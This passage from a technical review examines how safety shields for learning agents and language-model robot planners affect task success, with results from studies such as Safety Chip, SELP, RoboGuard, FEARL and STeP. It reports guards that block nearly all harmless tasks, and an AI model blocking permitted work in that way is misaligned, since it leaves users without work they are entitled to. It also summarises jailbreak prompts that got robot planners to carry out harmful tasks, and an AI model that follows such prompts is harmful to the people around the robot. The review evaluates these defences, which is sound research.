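A policy that is shielded only after training has not learned to adapt to the shield. This helps to explain why the simulated drone of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues lost return when they added the filter after training. Its reward did not discourage breaking the limits, so its policy had broken them in 83 per cent of its training steps, and the filter had to keep correcting its actions.

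For their real drone, the spread over five flights per policy shows which differences are reliable:

| Training in simulation | Return of the real drone with the filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 ± 7.7 | 47.7% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 311.7 ± 4.4 | 14.3% |
| With filter and correction penalty | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 6.3% |

The first and last rows differ by about 53 points, far more than the variation between flights, while the last two rows differ by no more than that variation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that adaptation mattered more on the real drone because its filter was more conservative and so changed the drone's behaviour more.

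Adding a shield late can also have almost no effect on reward. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 Atari games, such as not letting a gun overheat. Without shields, every agent they tested violated 24 of these properties. They had no usable model of the games, so their shield uses the game's emulator to simulate future moves. It executes the action the agent ranks highest among those from which some sequence of moves stays safe for the next H steps.

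With a five-step lookahead (H = 5) and no retraining, the shield made two agents, DQN and IQN, satisfy all the properties that depend only on the last few moves. Each test covered 30 different starts. Rewards rose only marginally on average. But one agent still violated 26 properties in every run, and the other violated 21. In bowling, for instance, the agent makes a bad throw hundreds of frames before the ball misses all the pins, too early for a five-step shield to detect the problem. Looking further ahead quickly takes too much computation, because with 18 actions there are up to 18⁵ (about 1.9 million) sequences of five moves and 3.6 trillion of ten.

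This shield also allows the agent's own action when no safe sequence exists, so it interferes little when a property is hard to satisfy. Correcting simple mistakes barely lowered reward in these games, but enforcing all 43 properties might lower it much more.

### When a cautious shield prevents the task

The clearest losses in task completion come from shields that block safe actions. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) studies two or three robots that move to their targets on a grid without communicating. Each robot sees only a limited number of cells around it and the rough direction of its target.

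They compared two shields. The cautious one allows an action only if it is safe in every state the robots might be in, which often means staying put. The permissive one first separates these states according to what the robots would observe in them, so it rules out fewer actions. Both prevented every collision. The table gives the results for robots that chose at random among the allowed actions on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles:

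| Robots | Range of view | Shield | Collision | No action left | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 cells | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 cells | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 cells | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 cells | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2 cells | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

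With two robots that could see two cells, the cautious shield reduced completed tasks to a fifth of the unshielded level, and the permissive shield more than tripled them. The two shields would look equal if only collisions were counted. When the robots could not see their surroundings, the permissive shield helped very little, because in a third of the runs it could no longer find an action that was certain to be safe.

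On a 3-by-3 grid, robots trained with the cautious shield did only slightly better than robots that moved at random under it. Robots trained with the permissive shield did well, and adding that shield only after training worked about as well. Adding a shield after training is therefore not always harmful. These robots could usually reach their targets by a small detour, whereas the drone's whole flight path ran close to its limits.

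A poorly aligned grid can cause similar losses. Brorholt and colleagues compared shields built on ordinary grids with shields built on better-aligned ones for a satellite, a bouncing ball and a pole on a cart, each with two ways of describing the state to the learner. Compared with using no shield, the ordinary grid worsened the result in four of the six cases, improved it in one and left it unchanged in one. The better-aligned grid improved the result in five cases and left it unchanged in one. On the cart, for example, the agent's cost rose from 0.007 to 0.019 with the ordinary grid and fell to 0.001 with the better-aligned one. Some differences are tiny, and the paper reports no spread, so their direction is uncertain.

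### When to expect a gain or a loss

Shields speed up learning most when avoiding danger is the hardest part of the task. An unshielded agent then spends much of its training crashing, and if each crash ends the episode, it rarely reaches the later parts of the task. The Safety Gymnasium results in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* fit this explanation, since the filter helped more on the task where exploration often led to crashes. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues likewise found that the advantage in learning speed grew as their drone became harder to keep safe.

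A shield has little effect on the reward when its rules concern a minor part of the task, as in Seaquest, or when it seldom intervenes. It reduces the reward when it blocks useful safe behaviour or when the agent keeps proposing actions that the shield replaces with poor ones. A time limit can add to the loss, as it did for Carr and colleagues' rover, which spent short episodes recharging. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that an agent that never enters unsafe states may also learn its task less well, because experience of those states can help it to generalise.

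The choice of tasks favours shields, because in most of these experiments a violation ends the episode or loses the agent points, so the agent has little to gain from breaking the rules. But a strict shield lowers the return when the specification forbids a rewarding behaviour, such as flying the full figure of eight or taking a narrow gap in the wind.

The tasks are also small. Yang and Yoshida's 4-by-4 grid has seven free cells, and Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds have a precise model. In such settings, over-restriction is easy to avoid or diagnose, and an agent can try nearly every route. The experiments are therefore more reliable evidence of why shields help or harm than of how much reward a robot in a busy building would lose by using one.

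Even the real drone flew under favourable conditions. It followed one known path, and a motion-capture system measured its position. To keep the filter usable, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues designed it for model errors of up to 0.0515, although they had measured errors of up to 0.1267. A filter designed for the largest error would have restricted the drone more.

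## Shields on language-model robot planners and their measured effect on tasks

A language model can plan for a robot without training on that robot. Its prompt contains the user's instruction, a text description of the surroundings and a list of actions the robot can carry out, such as "walk to kitchen" or "grab book". The model writes an action, a program matches it to an entry in the list, and the robot's controller executes it. The program then adds the action to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the model writes "done". Some planners write the whole sequence at once, or write it as a short computer program. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement commands.

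Most of the agents in the earlier experiments learned by trial and error, often with the shield in place. A language-model planner is usually already trained when engineers add the shield at deployment. However, if the shield returns a written explanation of why it blocked an action, the planner can read it and may find another way to finish the task.

### Who writes the specification

People state rules in everyday language, but a shield needs a formula. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, relied on experts for this step. In their system, Safety Chip, experts in LTL write each rule in English, a language model translates it, and the experts check the result. For example, "Don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge" becomes

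¬grabbed(pie) U in(fish, fridge).

Under the usual definition of U, this formula has a small error that is easy to miss, because it requires the fish to end up in the fridge and the English sentence doesn't. Elsewhere, Yang and colleagues use a weaker operator, W, which drops this requirement.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues presented SELP, a planner that works without an expert, at a robotics conference in 2025. A language model paraphrases the user's command 20 times and translates each paraphrase into ten formulas. A program then groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence and picks the largest group. This voting raised the share of correct translations from 88.4 to 98.0 per cent for drone commands and from 87.4 to 95.2 per cent for a robot arm. It fails when the model misreads a command the same way most of the time, because the largest group then contains the wrong formula.

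*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system in which the designer writes only general rules, such as not harming anyone. A separate language model, which never receives the user's prompt, turns these rules into LTL formulas for the places and objects on the robot's current map. In *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model writes the whole specification in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and measured quantities to the operators of LTL. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026), engineers, rather than a language model, write the rules for the FEARL system as limits on sensor readings.

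| System | Source of the specification | What the system checks | What follows a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip | Experts' rules, in LTL | Each action | An explanation and a request for another action |
| SELP | User's command, in LTL | Each action, as the model writes it | A new draw without the blocked action |
| RoboGuard | Designer's general rules, in LTL for the scene | The whole plan | A plan that satisfies the safety formula |
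| FEARL | Engineers' limits on sensor readings | Each movement command | A safe command instead |
| STeP | User's instruction, in STL | The motion during execution | A new plan |

### Blocking an action and explaining why

Safety Chip translates all the rules into one automaton. When the planner proposes an action, Safety Chip checks whether the automaton could still reach an accepting state after it, meaning a state in which the plan has satisfied every rule. If not, Safety Chip blocks the action, and a language model explains the violation to the planner. The planner may write "done" only when the automaton is in an accepting state.

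In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a robot has to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. The planner proposes grabbing the book, but Safety Chip blocks the action because a rule requires the robot to turn on the coffee machine first. The planner then sends the robot to the coffee machine. Once the book is on the shelf, the planner writes "done", but Safety Chip rejects this too because the rules now require that the robot visit the television and that there be mail on the office table. Safety Chip can therefore enforce requirements as well as prohibitions, as long as the planner eventually tries to stop.

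Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules concerned only the order of visiting four rooms, and the other also concerned objects. The planner was GPT-4. Success means reaching the goal, whether or not the robot broke a rule on the way, and safety means breaking none:

| Planner | Success, room rules | Safety, room rules | Success, object rules | Safety, object rules |
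|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The shield did not reduce task success when the formulas were correct. When experts had not checked the formulas, success was 22 points lower for room rules and 10 points lower for object rules. The planner and the shield were the same in both cases, so mistranslated rules account for the difference.

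The tasks were favourable to the shield because all of them could be completed without breaking its rules. Each prompt also included a worked example with the correct sequence of actions for the same goal, so the planner only had to work out the detours.

Yang and colleagues tested planners on Spot, a four-legged robot, using two tasks with up to ten rules. With the rules written as expert-checked formulas, the planner reached 98 per cent success and 100 per cent safety. With the same rules in plain language, it also reached 98 per cent success but only 34 per cent safety, and it broke at least one rule every time there were more than five. A planner that wrote computer code reached 53 per cent success and 55 per cent safety. These figures measure planning alone, because Yang and colleagues assumed correct translations and no mechanical failures.

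In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. Both planners without a shield tried to complete the task and broke the rules, whereas Safety Chip correctly stopped the robot before it reached an unsafe state. If a study counted such tasks in its success rate, the shield would seem to cause failures that actually result from the rules.

These tests used models from 2023. Newer planners may follow long lists of rules better, which would narrow the safety gap, but a shield with a wrong formula would still block the right action.

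### Removing actions while the model writes

SELP changes the probabilities from which a language model draws its next words. Suppose the user wants landmark B visited before landmark A. The planner has written "go to" and gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. It draws A, but the automaton can't reach an accepting state after that, so SELP sets the probability of A to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.25. B rises to 0.76 and D to 0.16, and the planner draws again.

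SELP checks only the actions that the planner samples, but the safe actions keep their relative probabilities, so the result is the same as removing every unsafe action beforehand. Its technique, constrained decoding, is therefore a form of pre-shielding. Unlike Safety Chip, it needs access to the model's probabilities. The planner also gets no explanation when an action is blocked, so it may not learn that its whole approach is wrong.

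Wu and colleagues tested SELP on 500 tasks for a simulated drone and 500 for a simulated robot arm, with and without constrained decoding:

| Measure | Drone, without | Drone, with | Arm, without | Arm, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that complete the task | 95.4% | 100% | 88.4% | 99.4% |
| Plans that complete it and obey all rules | 80.8% | 95.2% | 69.6% | 93.6% |
| Execution time (simulation steps) | 541.0 | 581.9 | 816.9 | 805.2 |
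| Planning time (seconds) | 2.9 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 7.6 |

The shield raised task completion because SELP's formula contains the task as well as the rules. If the user wants every room on a floor visited, the automaton rejects any step that would make this impossible. A shield that enforces only prohibitions can't raise task completion in this way.

The drone's plans took 7.6 per cent longer to execute with constrained decoding. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the change in the model's probabilities, but they averaged the times over safe plans only. The shield made more plans safe, and if the additional safe plans were for harder tasks, the average would rise without any individual plan taking longer.

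The same tests compared GPT-4 with and without Safety Chip. Adding Safety Chip raised completion from 78.2 to 91.8 per cent for the drone and from 66.0 to 86.2 per cent for the arm. Planning took much longer, about 28 seconds instead of 2 for the drone, because each time Safety Chip blocks an action, the planner has to make further calls to the language model.

### Checking the whole plan

After the planner has produced a complete plan, RoboGuard translates it into a sequence of propositions, such as "go to region 1", and runs an automaton for the safety formula over that sequence. If the run ends in an accepting state, RoboGuard leaves the plan unchanged. Otherwise, it returns only the safety formula, and the robot follows a plan that satisfies it.

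Ravichandran and colleagues describe RoboGuard as following the proposed plan as far as safety allows. They adapted its algorithm from a method that ranks many requirements and keeps as many of the important ones as possible. RoboGuard has only two requirements, the safety formula and the plan as a whole. The algorithm therefore keeps the entire plan or discards all of it, even if only one of ten steps is unsafe. Its interference is minimal only if measured in whole plans instead of steps.

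The safety formula can change while the robot is moving. In one experiment, the planner was told to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid and let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, the language model added a rule that kept the robot from driving into them.

RoboGuard did not reduce the completion rate on harmless tasks, which was 100 per cent with and without it, both in simulation and on a real wheeled robot. But there were only ten such tasks, all of which involved locating objects or inspecting ordinary areas. If RoboGuard caused 26 per cent of all harmless tasks to fail, a test of ten would still have no failures about one time in twenty.

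The study mainly tested harmful tasks. The planner itself refused almost all harmful requests that were worded plainly. When prompts were designed to get round these refusals, it carried out 92.3 per cent of the harmful tasks in simulation without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2 per cent when the attacker had full access to its internal state. On the real robot, RoboGuard reduced the rate from 100 per cent to zero. The remaining failures occurred because the language model that writes the formulas sometimes left out a rule or got it wrong.

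### RoboGuard and SELP in other researchers' tests

Later tests produced less favourable results. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) compared both systems with its own, SafeGate, which examines a command before any planning starts. SafeGate uses a language model to list possible hazards, then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or ask the user a question. The benchmark had 83 safe, 100 unsafe and 47 ambiguous commands.

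| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 of 83 | 0 of 100 |
| SELP | 71 of 83 | 26 of 100 |
| RoboGuard | 62 of 83 | 39 of 100 |

RoboGuard accepted fewer safe commands than SELP and more unsafe ones. Strictness can't explain this, because a stricter shield would accept fewer of both. RoboGuard's rules fitted these commands badly. Many of the hazards came from missing information, such as the unknown contents of a bottle, and neither RoboGuard nor SELP can ask for it. Obi and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the system that did best on it. The table counts accepted commands, not completed tasks.

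Asking for clarification can also block safe commands. When Obi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same three options without SafeGate's structure, it accepted no unsafe commands but asked for clarification on 48 per cent of the safe ones.

Rejecting a whole plan reduces task success most when only part of the instruction is harmful. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tests instructions that combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one. RoboGuard and two other systems accept or reject such an instruction as a whole, and their task success fell to between 16 and 20 per cent. RuleGraph, the paper's own planner, reached 83.51 per cent. On purely harmful instructions, where refusing everything is correct, all the systems scored above 80 per cent. Every harmful plan that RoboGuard failed to block resulted from an incorrect LTL formula.

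### Two guards on the same planner

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached six protective systems to the same GPT-4o-based planner. They ran 300 harmless tasks in a household simulator, and also harmful tasks with prompts designed to get past the planner's refusals. Two of the systems check every action just before the robot carries it out. AgentSpec compares each action with fixed rules, and RoboSafe uses a language model to write and apply the checks.

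| Measure | No guard | AgentSpec | RoboSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks in which the guard intervened | – | 3.36% | 91.00% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 64.77% | 63.76% | 11.33% |
| Harmful tasks in which the guard intervened | – | 19.53% | 92.76% |
| Harmful tasks that ended in harm | 47.74% | 35.55% | 5.75% |
| Running time on harmless tasks, relative to no guard | 1 | 1.03 | 4.45 |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it intervened in harmless tasks almost as often as in harmful ones, so most of its protection came from stopping nearly everything. AgentSpec lowered task completion by about one percentage point and intervened far more often in harmful tasks than in harmless ones, but it missed four out of five harmful tasks.

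RoboSafe can send the planner a correction instead of ending the task. It did not intervene in only 27 of the 300 harmless tasks, yet the robot completed 34, so at least seven succeeded despite an intervention. Replanning therefore rescued very few of the tasks in which RoboSafe intervened. It seems to have rescued nearly all the blocked tasks in the tests of Safety Chip, but there the rules were correct and every task had a permitted solution, whereas replanning can't help when a shield blocks the task itself.

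In the same comparison, RoboGuard reduced the share of harmful tasks that ended in harm to 23.85 per cent and made harmless tasks take 2.77 times as long. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments with a second language model as the planner, and the overall ranking of the systems stayed the same.

### Overriding movement commands

A vision-language-action (VLA) model produces several commands a second, which leaves little time to explain why a command was blocked and wait for a new plan. Shields for these models therefore usually replace the blocked command. Their rules concern distances and contact, because a single command doesn't express a task such as "put the mail on the table".

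FEARL divides the robot's policy in two. A large model processes the image and the instruction and passes a short list of numbers to a small neural network, which also receives the sensor readings and picks the command. The small network has only two layers of 32 units, so a program can analyse it before deployment. Each rule has the form

G(sensor reading in R → command not in U),

where R is a set of dangerous readings and U the set of commands that are unsafe there. A rule might forbid driving forward when the laser scanner detects an obstacle just ahead. These are safety properties without memory, so FEARL can't enforce rules on the order of actions, as Safety Chip can.

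The program looks for regions of readings in which the small network satisfies the rules regardless of the numbers it receives from the large model. The shield stays off in those regions. Elsewhere, it checks each command and replaces unsafe ones. The analysis is statistical and allows a small error rate, set at 0.5 per cent of the verified region in simulation.

Corsi and colleagues tested FEARL in simulation with the shield off and on:

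| Task | Success, off | Success, on | Violations, off | Violations, on | Commands replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arena | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, VLA | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.74% |

With the vision-language-action (VLA) model, the shield replaced about one command in ninety, but the success rate fell by 11.9 percentage points. Only 2.7 per cent of the unshielded runs had ended in a violation, so the shield mostly caused runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. A low intervention rate doesn't guarantee a high success rate, since one replaced command can determine whether a run succeeds.

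The size of the verified region doesn't predict the cost either. It covered 91.2 per cent of the possible inputs for the VLA and 78.9 per cent for the custom model, which lost much less. Corsi and colleagues prove that the loss in return is at most

T · d · u · R,

where T is the number of steps, u the unverified share of the inputs, R the highest possible return, and d the highest density with which the policy visits any input, compared with uniform visits. Since d can't be below 1, the bound for the VLA with runs of up to 500 steps is at least 500 · 1 · 0.088 = 44 times the highest possible return. It therefore puts no useful limit on the loss.

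### What 18 episodes can show

Corsi and colleagues also ran a version of the indoor system on a real wheeled robot for 18 episodes. The robot succeeded in 61.1 per cent of episodes both with and without the shield, but it collided in 27.8 per cent of episodes without the shield and in none with it. The shield intervened in 7.8 per cent of steps.

These percentages correspond to 11 successes in each condition, with 5 collisions without the shield and none with it. If the shield had no effect on collisions, all five would occur in the same condition by chance in about 4.5 per cent of such experiments, so there is some evidence that the shield prevented collisions.

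The evidence on task success is much weaker. With 18 episodes in each condition, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in success runs from about −32 to +32 percentage points. The shield could have had no effect on success, or reduced it by 11.9 points as in simulation, or by considerably more. To narrow the interval to 5 points either way, Corsi and colleagues would have needed more than 700 episodes per condition.

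The equal success rates also don't show whether the runs in which the shield prevented a collision went on to succeed. If no run with a collision counted as a success, the unshielded robot had 11 successes, 5 collisions and 2 other failures, and the shielded robot had 11 successes and 7 other failures. The shield would then have turned collisions into safe failures without increasing the number of completed tasks.

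### When the shield stops the robot from finishing

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a shield that discards any command that would move a robot arm into a forbidden zone. The shield reduced violations, but task success with it was zero on every task. Each command sets several of the arm's joints at once, and the shield discarded the whole command. On a task with two arms, it monitored only one, so thousands of violations remained.

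A shield that works with one policy can fail with another. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds AEGIS, a shield for such models, to a policy that had learned from earlier failures. Completion collapsed on both tasks because the policy's route led through an area where the shield kept intervening. The same happened when the shield received exact object positions from the simulator, so perception errors weren't the cause.

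AEGIS did much better in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), where it reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.62 to 35.74 per cent and raised the share that succeeded without a collision from 29.35 to 44.90 per cent. A designer therefore can't assume that a shield's measured effect on one robot policy's task success will hold for another policy.

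### Task success and safe success

Safe success is the share of runs in which a robot completes the task without violating a rule. It measures how often the robot does what the user asked for, which neither the success rate nor the violation rate does. The success rate can include runs that broke a rule, and a robot can avoid violations by doing nothing.

The other two figures don't determine it. If T is the share of runs that complete the task and V the share with a violation, safe success lies between

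max(0, T − V) and min(T, 1 − V).

With T = 60 per cent and V = 40 per cent, for example, it can be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent.

Torshizi and colleagues report all three figures for STeP. The system splits its STL formula into stages, each with its own goal, and applies the safety requirements in every stage. Its controller plans about 1.6 seconds ahead and favours motions that satisfy the formula by a wide margin. If the margin for a safety requirement becomes too small, or a stage runs out of time, the language model receives a record of what happened and writes a new plan. STeP uses the specification to choose movements, whereas a shield corrects movements that another component has chosen.

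The test set consisted of 49 simulated tasks for a robot arm with requirements on space, order and timing. The table compares STeP with SmolVLA, a small VLA, and with a version of STeP that has a cost function in place of the formula:

| System | Task success | Violations | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |
| STeP with a cost function | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |

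SmolVLA has a higher task success rate than the version with a cost function, but a lower safe success rate. On the 11 tasks with timing requirements, SmolVLA completed 36 per cent, none of them safely. Violation rate alone can also be a poor guide to safe success. On the seven tasks that combined several kinds of requirement, SmolVLA and STeP both had a violation rate of 14 per cent, but STeP completed 86 per cent of the tasks safely and SmolVLA completed none at all.

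STeP differs from SmolVLA in more than its shield, since it also reads object positions directly from the simulator and plans its movements with a different method. The version with a cost function is the fairer comparison because it shares most of STeP's other parts. On tasks without added requirements, STeP succeeded in 82 per cent of runs and SmolVLA in 87 per cent.

Torshizi and colleagues also tested replanning on a task in which the robot had to close a drawer blocked by a ketchup bottle. With up to three new plans per trial, the robot succeeded in 11 of 20 trials when the language model received the record of the failed attempt, and in 4 of 20 when it didn't.

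### Where the prevented violations go

Safe success also makes it possible to trace what a shield does with the runs it makes safe. Every run ends in safe success, in a violation, or in neither, which means that the robot stayed safe but didn't finish. *CarryOn* (2026) reports the first two shares for a VLA with a shield that checks distances, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* does so for its own shield. The last column is what remains:

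| Test | Shield | Safe success | Violation | Safe but unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CarryOn* | Off | 25.3% | 52.6% | 22.1% |
| *CarryOn* | On | 25.6% | 6.1% | 68.3% |
| Moving hazards | Off | 29.4% | 65.6% | 5.0% |
| Moving hazards | On | 50.4% | 27.3% | 22.3% |

The shield in *CarryOn* prevented most violations but hardly changed the share of runs that completed the task safely, because the runs it made safe ended, on balance, without completing the task. But around moving hazards, violations fell by 38 percentage points and safe completions rose by 21. So more than half of the runs in which the shield prevented a collision went on to complete the task, perhaps because a robot can often wait for a moving obstacle to pass and then continue.

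Overall task success around moving hazards, with or without a collision, was 62.93 per cent without the shield and 61.38 per cent with it. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the test also didn't show that the two rates are within 3 percentage points of each other. The shield could still slightly reduce overall success, but it increases safe success by much more.

For planners that can replan, the most informative measure is what happens after the shield refuses an action. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports four figures for an agent with a delivery mission: the violation rate, the delivery rate, the share of refusals after which the agent still delivers within the rules, and the number of extra planning rounds. In its test with a small language model, the unshielded agent reached a forbidden state in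 6 of 12 episodes with manipulated input and in 1 of 12 without. With so few episodes, the 95 per cent interval for the rate with manipulated input runs from 25 to 75 per cent. The paper therefore measures the shield's effect on the task with a scripted planner, which behaves the same way in every run, so that the shield is the only difference between shielded and unshielded runs. However, a scripted planner can't show how well a language model would use the explanation of a refusal.

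## Which results hold for a language-model planner

Researchers proved most of the results on permissiveness and reward for agents that play finite games or learn by trial and error. A language-model planner is a different kind of agent, so each result applies only if its premises still hold.

### From text and images to symbols

The correctness proof of Alshiekh and colleagues concerns the sequence of labels and actions that the agent, the shield and the environment produce together. It does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so a language model can replace the learning agent. For a safety property, the shield remains correct and maximally permissive as long as its labels and action symbols match what happens in the world and the abstraction fits the environment.

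In a simulated grid, the labels match the state exactly because the simulator supplies them. A household robot gets its labels from a camera, and a program has to match the planner's sentences to actions. If a rule forbids putting metal in the microwave, the shield will block a harmless action when the vision software mistakes a ceramic bowl for steel, and allow a violation when it mistakes a steel bowl for ceramic.

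Naming errors have the same two effects. The planner's step "heat the soup" may refer to the stove, while the matching program picks "put bowl in microwave". The shield then blocks an action that the planner didn't propose. If the shield and the robot's controller use separate matching programs, the shield may approve using the stove while the controller starts the microwave. A more permissive shield can't correct any of these errors, because even a correct decision would be based on the wrong symbols.

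Designers can protect the robot against misperception, but this makes the shield less permissive. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses labelled data to estimate a range for each probability that a perception system confuses one state with another. The shield allows an action only if it is safe with probability at least β for all values in those ranges.

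In their example there are two states, and the action is safe only in the first. Before the latest observation, the probability of the first state lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The observation has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in the first state and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. In the worst case, Bayes' rule gives the first state a probability of

0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54.

The shield blocks the action when β = 0.6 and allows it when β = 0.5. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would compute 0.73 and allow the action in both cases. Carr and colleagues' shield, which ignores probabilities, would block it in both because the second state is possible. Too much caution can also leave a robot in what *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls a "stuck" state, which is not unsafe but in which the shield accepts no action.

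An approved plan can fail in the physical world even when its symbols are correct. In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to plan for robots and tested two of them on a desktop arm that stacks blocks. A vision-language model turned photographs into a planning problem, and a verifier checked each plan before the arm moved. The verifier accepted 36 of 60 plans, but the arm failed to complete 9 of those 36 because it placed a block imprecisely or couldn't reach high enough.

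### When the translated rule is wrong

A shield is maximally permissive relative to the formula it receives. If that formula differs from the rule people had in mind, the shield can block plans that obey the rule and allow plans that violate it.

A single formula can make a shield both accept an unsafe plan and block a safe one. In a test from *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, an instruction would leave an oven running with its door open. RoboGuard's language model wrote G ¬switchoff(oven), which forbids turning the oven off. RoboGuard accepted the dangerous plan, and the same formula would have stopped a robot from turning the oven off to make the kitchen safe. In another test, the instruction was to move a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet. The language model turned this attacker's goal into a safety requirement, with a formula that required the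 detector to end up on a closet shelf.

Several recent studies measured how often language models translate English into the correct formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) used 1,475 generated formulas, each described in four English sentences, some of which were also rewritten as instructions for a robot that moves among coloured regions. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested sentences whose terms a model has to interpret in context.

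| Study | Material | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Software requirements | 63–83% at the first attempt |
| Bayat and colleagues | Sentences with abstract statements | 45–69% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Robot instructions | 48% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Sentences that depend on context | 28% (own system), 7–15% (older general models) |

These rates are far below the 95 to 98 per cent that SELP reached on commands for a drone and a robot arm. Part of the difference comes from the formulas, which Bayat and colleagues generated at random with up to nine nested temporal operators. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, and household rules are usually simpler. Problems in the English sentences also lowered accuracy. After checking sentences that every model had got wrong, Bayat and colleagues rewrote 29 per cent of their paraphrases, which raised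 average accuracy by 9 to 11 points. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a benchmark requirement so garbled that no translator could have recovered its meaning.

Translators also have difficulty linking words to objects. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68 to 69 per cent of the abstract sentences correctly but only 48 per cent of the robot instructions. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that existing translators lack accurate components for this step. A syntax check doesn't catch such errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL*'s own tests, 94 per cent of the formulas were well formed, but only 28 per cent had the right meaning.

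A short rule can still be hard to translate. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allows manual override in a certain mode except under two special conditions. A typical wrong answer was

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

where a stands for the mode, e and h for the two conditions, and p for permission to override. The formula grants permission when neither condition holds, but it doesn't withhold permission when one does. Only 5 of 30 attempts were correct, and four of the six models failed all five of their attempts. For those four, voting over repeated translations, as SELP does, would have selected a wrong formula.

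The chance of an error also grows with the number of rules. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of translating each rule correctly, independently of the others, it has about a 60 per cent chance of translating all of a set of ten correctly.

To guard against translation errors, Bayat and colleagues translate the formula back into English with fixed grammatical templates and ask the user to confirm it before they compute a controller. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) avoids translating the logic at all. In its planner, HERACLEs, a person writes the formula and describes only the sub-tasks in English. The formula can require, for example, that a pen go to location D only after a drink or an apple has gone to location E. The language model works out how to carry out each delivery but has no influence on the order. This removes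 errors from translating the logic, but the person writing the formula has to know LTL.

### Adapting a planner that is already trained

The theorem that a perfect filter does not reduce reward applies to the best policy under the filter, which a learning agent approaches by training with the filter in place. An off-the-shelf language model has not had this training, so it may keep proposing blocked actions even when a good safe plan exists, and the loss from poor adaptation can persist. Reducing that loss requires feedback during the task or further training of the model.

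*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) tested feedback without changing the planner. One language model proposes actions, and an automaton checks each action against a set of LTL rules. If the action breaks a rule, the planner receives an error message and proposes another action. After a run, a second language model reads the record and writes new rules, such as a rule against crafting a wooden pickaxe if the agent already has one.

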